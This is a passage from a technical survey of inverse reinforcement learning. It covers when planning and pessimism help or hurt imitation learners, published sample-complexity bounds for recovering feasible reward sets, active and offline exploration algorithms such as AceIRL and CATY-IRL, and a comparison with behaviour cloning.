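Planning helped most while the reward was still changing. Early in training, the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy acting alone. Once the reward had settled, the policy did better. The planner can respond to a new reward immediately, which avoids the lag of single-loop methods.

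### When staying near the expert hurts

With few demonstrations, the learner has little data to stay near. When given 5 demonstrations instead of 64, HyPER performed poorly, probably because its model was inaccurate. HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free IRL methods. SAILOR did well on a door-opening task with only one to five demonstrations, but it also trained its model on a large amount of the learner's own experience.

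Demonstrations can also differ. If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a penalty for leaving a cloned policy can push the learner towards the average path, which runs into the obstacle. Ren and colleagues give this kind of averaging as a reason for caution about such penalties.

Poor demonstrations cause a different problem. If the expert takes a long detour, a pessimistic learner gives the untried shortcut a low value and never discovers that it is safe. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which pessimism protects against suboptimal demonstrations, but their own IRL experiments used expert data, so those experiments don't show which effect is larger.

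Pessimism can also discourage recovery. Suppose the learner slips off the expert's path into a new state, where one action leads back and another leads into a ditch. Neither action is in the data, so both may have a value of −100, and the learner then has no reason to turn back. It can learn to do so only by making this mistake during training and trying the action that leads back, which adds the transition to the buffer and allows the action's value to rise.

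The experiments support this account. In HalfCheetah with a 1% chance of a random action at each step, cloning peaked at 78% of the expert's return and the pessimistic learner at 107%. Soft Actor-Critic with expert replay reached 100% without pessimism, so most of the gain over cloning came from the learner's own experience. MPAIL2's robot at first continued the demonstrated motion after missing a grasp, but after about 10 minutes of practice it learned to try the grasp again.

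Experience may not be enough if the learner can't act as the expert did. Wu and Choudhury argue that expert replay still helps, because the learner can use the parts of a demonstration it can reproduce. Their second modification is riskier. For the robot that can't feel where to insert its peg, the expert's next action may be worth 10, while the robot's best policy earns only 2. The target is then at least 10, so the robot learns to seek out a state in which it usually fails. Ren and colleagues conjecture that hybrid training is robust when the learner can't adopt the expert's policy. Wu and colleagues doubt that pessimism is the right approach in that case, because the learner may need to reach the same goal by a different route.

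## How much data and computation inverse reinforcement learning needs

Published bounds on the data and computation that inverse reinforcement learning needs differ widely, mostly because they measure different resources and assume different goals. Some grow with the number of states and others with its square. Some grow with the third power of the horizon and others with the fifth, while the lower bound of Swamy and colleagues is exponential. The resource may be demonstrations, interactions or running time, and the goal may be to find one reward that fits, the whole feasible reward set, or only a good policy. Finding one reward that fits a flawless expert takes no data or computation, because a reward of zero makes every policy optimal.

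Below, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon$ is the error we accept and $\delta$ is the probability of failure we accept.

### Errors in the feasible reward set

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, show that every reward under which a flawless expert is optimal has the form

$$r(s,a)=-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[\pi_E(a\mid s)=0]+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

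$V$ can be any function of the state, and $\zeta(s,a)\ge0$ is the loss from an action that the expert never takes. In the example with the corridor and the dock, if $\zeta=0.9$ for both actions that the robot avoids, then $V=9$ in the corridor and $V=10$ in the dock give Reward A from the first section. Lowering $V$ in the dock to 0 gives Reward B.

A learner has to put estimates $\hat\pi_E$ and $\hat P$ into this formula. Metelli and colleagues prove that for every feasible reward, the estimated set contains a reward that differs from it at each state and action by at most

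$$\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[\pi_E(a\mid s)=0,\ \hat\pi_E(a\mid s)>0]+\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|.$$

The first term comes from actions that the learner wrongly attributes to the expert, and the second from errors in the estimated transition rule. Conversely, every reward in the estimated set must have a feasible reward nearby. Otherwise a learner could return every possible reward and never miss a feasible one.

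The policy error is easy to remove if the expert is deterministic, because one visit to a state reveals the expert's action there. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives how many demonstrations this takes. If the expert visits a state in a fraction $p$ of episodes, $N$ demonstrations all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Summing this over $n$ states, the rarest of which has frequency $p_{\min}$, shows that $\ln(n/\delta)/p_{\min}$ demonstrations are enough to cover every state with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 50 states, a rarest frequency of 2% and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 345.

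*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that all earlier theory on the sample complexity of IRL assumes a perfectly rational expert. If the expert is noisy, the learner must estimate how often the expert takes each action in a state. Estimating a probability near 70% to within two percentage points takes about 2,000 visits to that state.

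The transition error determines how the number of samples grows. If rewards are at most 1, values can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$, so after $n$ samples of a state-action pair the error in the reward is about $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$. A policy can run into this error at every step, which multiplies it by the effective horizon. Keeping the total below $\epsilon$ takes about

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

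samples. This agrees with the bound that Metelli and colleagues prove for sampling every pair equally often. Finding a good policy for a known reward takes about $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples, 100 times fewer when $\gamma=0.99$. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues could not tell whether IRL really is harder or whether their bound was too loose.

Their guarantee also covers new environments, but only if every reward that is feasible in the old environment is feasible in the new one. The jamming door violates this condition, since Reward B explains the robot's behaviour with a working door but not with a jamming one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses demonstrations from at least two experts with sufficiently different dynamics, which are enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics. A single expert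 can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first cycles through the available dynamics and then picks the most informative ones. Its bound on the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of dynamics available.

### Matching bounds with a generative model

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for the whole feasible set, with every entry of every reward correct to within $\epsilon$. Given a generative model, they prove that any algorithm needs a number of samples of order at least

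$$\frac{T^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(|S|+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

and that sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation accounts for each factor. Values can be as large as $T$, so for one fixed value function, $n$ samples of a state-action pair leave an error of about $T/\sqrt n$. But the feasible set contains rewards for every value function, so the estimate has to be good for all of them. The worst value function is high at next states whose probability the learner overestimates and low at those whose probability it underestimates, which raises the error to about $T\sqrt{|S|/n}$. Each pair therefore needs about $T^2|S|/\epsilon^2$ samples. If the transition rule can change from step to step, there are $|S||A|T$ combinations to sample, which gives $T^3|S|^2|A|/\epsilon^2$ samples in total. If the rule stays the same,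 $T^3$ becomes $T^2$. The term $\log(1/\delta)$ comes from requiring the estimate to be good with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 states, it exceeds $|S|$ only when $\delta$ is below $10^{-43}$.

Suppose 100 next states are equally likely and the learner has 1,000 samples. If a fixed value function is 1 on half of the states and −1 on the other half, the average error in its expected value is about 0.025. For the worst choice of ones and minus ones, the error is about 0.25. Reducing that worst-case error to 0.025 takes 100 times as many samples, which is the extra factor of $|S|$.

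The two bounds on the number of samples grow at the same rate, but they are too far apart to help in planning an experiment. For 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 20, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the lower bound is about 17 million samples and the upper bound is about 8 trillion.

The rates also depend on letting the reward vary freely with the state, action and step. Metelli and colleagues show that if rewards may depend only on the state, a tiny error in the transition rule can change the feasible set drastically. Suppose one door leads to a warm room 50.1% of the time and to a cold room otherwise, a second door leads to each room half the time, and an expert chooses the first. The warm room's reward must then be at least as high as the cold room's. A learner that estimates the 50.1% as 49.9% concludes the opposite. If the true rewards are 1 and −1, the closest reward in the estimated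 set is off by 1, however small the error in the probability. If rewards could depend on the action, a bonus of 0.002 for choosing the first door would make the true room rewards consistent with the expert's choice despite the error. State-only rewards can remove ambiguity when the dynamics are known exactly, as AIRL requires, but they can also make the answer very sensitive to estimation error.

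The bounds change again when the goal is to recover a single reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies a version of Ng and Russell's classical formulation, in which the reward must generate a policy that satisfies the optimality condition under the true dynamics. It gives a sample complexity of order $d^2\log(|S||A|)$, where $d$ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves a lower bound of order $|S|\log|S|$. This bound counts trajectories and applies to picking the right reward from a finite set of well-separated candidates, as Metelli and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper. If an action can lead to any state, $d=|S|$ and the upper bound is well above the lower one. Neither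 bound contains $\epsilon$, because the expert's actions must be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin.

### Active exploration

A generative model returns a sample for any state and action, but a robot has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the first guarantees for active IRL without a generative model. Its algorithm, AceIRL, can also query the expert's action in each state it visits.

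AceIRL tracks how uncertain the reward is at every state, action and step. The simple version treats this uncertainty as a reward. It uses the estimated model to find the policy that collects the most of it, follows that policy for a few episodes and updates its estimates. Exploration therefore adds its own inner loop, which solves a new forward problem in each round. The full version predicts how much a policy's visits would reduce the uncertainty, and considers only policies that could still be optimal. It finds its exploration policy by solving a convex optimization problem.

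In the worst case, both versions need about $T^5|S||A|/\epsilon^2$ samples, the same number that Lindner and colleagues prove for uniform sampling with a generative model. The full version needs fewer samples when the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest.

These results are consistent with the 2023 paper's $T^3|S|^2|A|/\epsilon^2$. Lindner and colleagues measure the error in an episode's total reward, which can be $T$ times the error in a single entry, and this accounts for the two extra powers of $T$. The factor of $|S|$ is missing because, according to the 2023 paper, the earlier analyses compared the true and estimated sets using one reference reward from each, which is easier than covering the worst reward in either set.

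The next table shows the average number of samples, over 50 runs, that each method needed to find a policy whose loss was below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. AceIRL updated its exploration policy every 50 episodes in the first two environments and after every episode in the others.

| Environment | Uniform sampling with a generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple | AceIRL, full |
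|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Grid world | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

The full version was clearly better than random exploration on the two harder problems, but it needed nearly six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a generative model. Methods with equal worst-case rates can differ by this much. Random exploration was good enough on the grid world. Updating the exploration policy every 200 episodes raised the full version's figure on the four paths to 16,160, close to that of random exploration.

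### Recorded episodes and online learning

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study learners that have only recorded episodes or ordinary interaction with the environment. They object that the earlier generative-model results require accuracy even in states that no policy can reach, and that the error measure used by Lindner and colleagues doesn't properly account for errors in the transition rule. They construct pairs of problems that are at distance zero under that measure but whose feasible rewards differ by 1 under their own.

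Their measure starts from the formula for feasible rewards, which gives one reward under the true model and another under the estimated model for each choice of $V$ and $\zeta$. They compare a chosen policy's expected future reward under each, averaged over the states the policy visits, and take the worst case over all $V$ and $\zeta$. When they recalculate the bound of Lindner and colleagues to cover every value function at once, it also grows with $|S|^2$.

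Their offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, has three steps:

1. Count transitions and expert actions in the data to estimate $P$ and $\pi_E$.
2. Put the estimates into the formula for feasible rewards.
3. Subtract a penalty that shrinks as a state-action pair appears more often in the data.

The penalty keeps the estimated reward at or below the true one with high probability. Without it, a planner might pursue a reward that exists only because of estimation error. A policy that is nearly optimal for the penalized estimate is also nearly optimal for the true reward, provided that the estimate is accurate along the path of some near-optimal policy. The expert's path meets this condition.

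The algorithm runs in polynomial time and never solves a forward problem. For a given $V$ and $\zeta$, computing the reward takes one pass over the states and actions. The online version adds an exploration phase that collects the data. The table gives the number of episodes needed when $\epsilon$ is small, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Data | Where the reward must be accurate | Enough episodes | Worst-case minimum |
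|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded under another policy | States visited by one chosen policy | $T^4\lvert S\rvert\,C\,M/\epsilon^2$ | $T^2\lvert S\rvert\,C\min(\lvert S\rvert,\lvert A\rvert)/\epsilon^2$ |
| The expert's own episodes | States visited by the expert | $T^3\lvert S\rvert\,M/\epsilon^2$ | – |
| Collected by the learner | States visited by any policy | $T^4\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert\,M/\epsilon^2$ | $T^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert\min(\lvert S\rvert,\lvert A\rvert)/\epsilon^2$ |

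$C$ measures how poorly the recorded data cover the chosen policy, and $M$ measures the variety of candidate value functions. $M$ is about $|S|$ if every value function is allowed, but it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of candidates. With a million candidates, $M$ is at most 14, even if there are a million states. Restricting the rewards to a small family can therefore greatly reduce the data needed.

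Apart from $M$, the offline rate resembles the rate for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder. That is a fair reading of the rates, but it needs two qualifications. First, the online theorem requires $\epsilon\le T^{-9}(|S||A|)^{-6}$. With 10 states, 10 actions and a horizon of 10, $\epsilon$ would have to be at most $10^{-21}$, and reaching that accuracy takes more than $10^{42}$ episodes. Second, the algorithm doesn't choose $V$ and $\zeta$. Setting both to zero gives a reward of zero before the penalty, so estimating the formula accurately doesn't resolve the original ambiguity.

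If no recorded episode includes a certain action, even unlimited data can't show where it leads. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) therefore replaces the feasible set with two sets that recorded data can determine. The smaller set contains the rewards feasible under every transition rule consistent with the data, and the larger set contains those feasible under at least one.

Suppose the robot's recordings never show what happens when it opens a hatch. A reward of 1 per step in the dock, with nothing higher anywhere else, belongs to the smaller set, because the hatch can't lead to anything better than the dock. If the reward also gives 2 per step in a storeroom that the recordings never show, it belongs only to the larger set, because the robot's behaviour is then optimal if the hatch leads back to the corridor but not if it leads to the storeroom.

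Earlier definitions of the feasible set required the expert to be optimal from every state, including those it never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* proves a negative result about the smaller set under that definition and concludes that the old feasible set isn't an interesting target for learning. A likely reason is that the expert's action could be anything in a state that is absent from the data. A reward that is certain to belong to the feasible set would have to make every action there optimal, wherever it led, which rules out most useful rewards.

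### Large state spaces

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, which is enormous in most applications. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in a linear MDP, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that any algorithm that accurately estimates the feasible set in a linear MDP still needs a number of expert samples proportional to $|S|$, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state.

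One unusual state can change the set of feasible weights. Imagine a million junctions and a single feature, which is 1 for turning left and −1 for turning right. If the expert always turns left, every non-negative weight on this feature is feasible. If the expert turns right at just one junction, only a weight of zero is feasible, because a positive weight makes that right turn a mistake and a negative weight makes the left turns mistakes. A learner that hasn't checked every junction can't rule out such an exception.

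Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about $T^5d(d+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$ episodes, regardless of the number of states, if the learner already knows the expert's policy in every state. But a finite set of demonstrations doesn't provide that knowledge.

Their solution, reward compatibility, measures how much the expert loses under a candidate reward instead of treating feasibility as all or nothing. The loss is $J^*(r)-J(\pi_E,r)$, where $J^*(r)$ is the best total reward that any policy can earn. The feasible set contains the rewards for which this loss is exactly zero. If the expert visits all the junctions equally often, one right turn among a million left turns reduces its reward by an average of two millionths per decision under a weight of 1. That weight is therefore almost perfectly compatible with the expert, although it isn't feasible.

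The CATY-IRL algorithm first explores the environment without any reward. It can then classify any proposed reward. It plans in the learned model to estimate $J^*(r)$, averages the reward over the demonstrations to estimate $J(\pi_E,r)$, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. In linear MDPs, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

A few thousand demonstrations can be enough because inverse reinforcement learning averages over them. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the horizon is 20 steps, the average over about 3,000 demonstrations estimates the expert's expected total reward under one given reward function to within 1 unit, with 95% confidence. The number of demonstrations needed for this estimate does not depend on the number of states.

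A low loss can be misleading because it depends on the reward's scale. Dividing a reward by 100 also divides the loss by 100, so any reward passes the test if it is small enough, and a reward of zero always passes. CATY-IRL also only checks rewards it is given, so a user who wants a single reward still needs an outer loop or some other rule for choosing one.

Suboptimal demonstrators can narrow the feasible set, the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. An optimal expert shows that the actions it avoids are no better than the ones it takes, but not how much worse they are. If a second demonstrator takes one of those actions and is known to lose little overall, the loss from that action can't be large. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that such demonstrators can shrink the feasible set significantly. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the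 feasible set for an expert whose loss lies in a known range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) needs no optimal expert and proves that the set shrinks as suboptimal demonstrations are added. It also gives an offline algorithm for large problems and tests it on a grid world and on fine-tuning a language model.

### Exploring once for every reward

CATY-IRL's first phase is reward-free exploration. The learner collects data before it has a reward function, and the data must be good enough to plan a nearly optimal policy for any reward given later. In IRL, the outer loop produces those rewards one after another. The learner interacts with the environment to collect data only once, and each reward update then requires only planning in the learned model.

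For problems with a table of states, Lazzati and colleagues prove that classifying rewards and reward-free exploration have the same worst-case lower bound on the number of episodes:

$$\frac{T^3|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\Big(|S|+\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

CATY-IRL matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound has the same formula as the one in the 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues, but it counts episodes of $T$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is an error in total reward. The 2023 bound counts single samples from a generative model and uses the error in each entry of the reward.

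Preparing for every reward takes about $|S|$ times as much data as solving for one known reward. Suppose a nested loop makes 200 reward updates and collects new data for each. By the leading terms of these bounds, exploring once for all rewards needs less data only if there are fewer than 200 states. A loop that reuses its old data would need less than this comparison assumes. However, the outer loop chooses each reward in response to the data, so data that are adequate for one fixed reward may be inadequate for the next.

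In the worst case, data can become the limiting factor before computation does. In the earlier cost table, 200 rounds of soft value iteration with 100 million states took 3.2 days. For the same problem, the $|S|^2|A|$ factor in the sample bound is $10^{17}$, before multiplying by $T^3/\epsilon^2$. Physical systems are usually far more regular than this worst case, so a learner that generalizes between similar states needs much less data. The bounds for linear MDPs formalize this, but it is usually impossible to verify that a real robot fits a linear MDP with known features.

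These polynomial bounds are compatible with the exponential one because they are polynomial in the number of states, and the number of states in the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Reward-free exploration also has to visit every leaf, but resetting the learner to states from expert demonstrations avoids the exponential search even when the state space is large.

### Is the loop worth its price?

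Someone who only wants a policy could clone the expert without learning a reward. Foster and colleagues found that the loss from cloning need not grow with the square of the horizon.

Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ of deterministic policies. The learner picks any policy in the class that reproduces every action in $n$ demonstrations. If a policy departs from the expert somewhere along a fraction $p$ of the expert's trajectories, it passes this test with probability $(1-p)^n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy with $p$ above $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ passes. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's loss is therefore at most

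$$J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\le R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.01$, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.8% of episodes. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, it loses at most 0.018, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

In the classical $T^2\epsilon$ bound, one factor of $T$ comes from the chance of a mistake in an episode and the other from the reward lost afterwards. The new argument removes the first factor by directly bounding the chance of a mistake in a whole episode. The logarithmic loss extends this to random policies, because the log-probabilities of the expert's actions sum to the log-probability of its choices over the entire trajectory.

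The bound can still depend on the horizon $T$ through both $R$ and $\ln|\Pi|$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the learner also trains a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues applies to policies of this kind, so the two results are consistent.

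This bound is a strong case for cloning when actions are discrete, one policy is shared across all steps, and the policy class contains the expert. It depends on the number of states only through the policy class. The goal in the feasible-set results is much more demanding than a user in this setting needs.

The case is weaker when the learner could recover from its mistakes. With a horizon of 1,000 and a reward of 1 per step, the cloning bound on the loss is 18, because it assumes the learner earns nothing after its first mistake. A learner that has practised recovering would lose no more than 0.02 if it makes at most one mistake per episode and that mistake loses only one step's reward. The argument also fails if no policy in the class can match the expert, since $p$ then can't fall to zero with any number of demonstrations. With continuous actions, a learner almost never reproduces the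 expert's action exactly, and small deviations can grow exponentially, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed.

A cloned policy also doesn't adapt when the dynamics change. Metelli and colleagues (2021) tested this on a 3 × 3 grid whose central cell contains an obstacle that pushes the agent back with a set probability, which was 80% in the demonstrations. Cloning was a valid alternative to IRL when the test grid used the same probability. As the probability fell to 50%, 20% and 0%, the cloned policy got steadily worse because it kept following a route suited to the old obstacle, while a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal. The test favoured IRL because the learner knew the new dynamics exactly and used rewards that depended only on the state.
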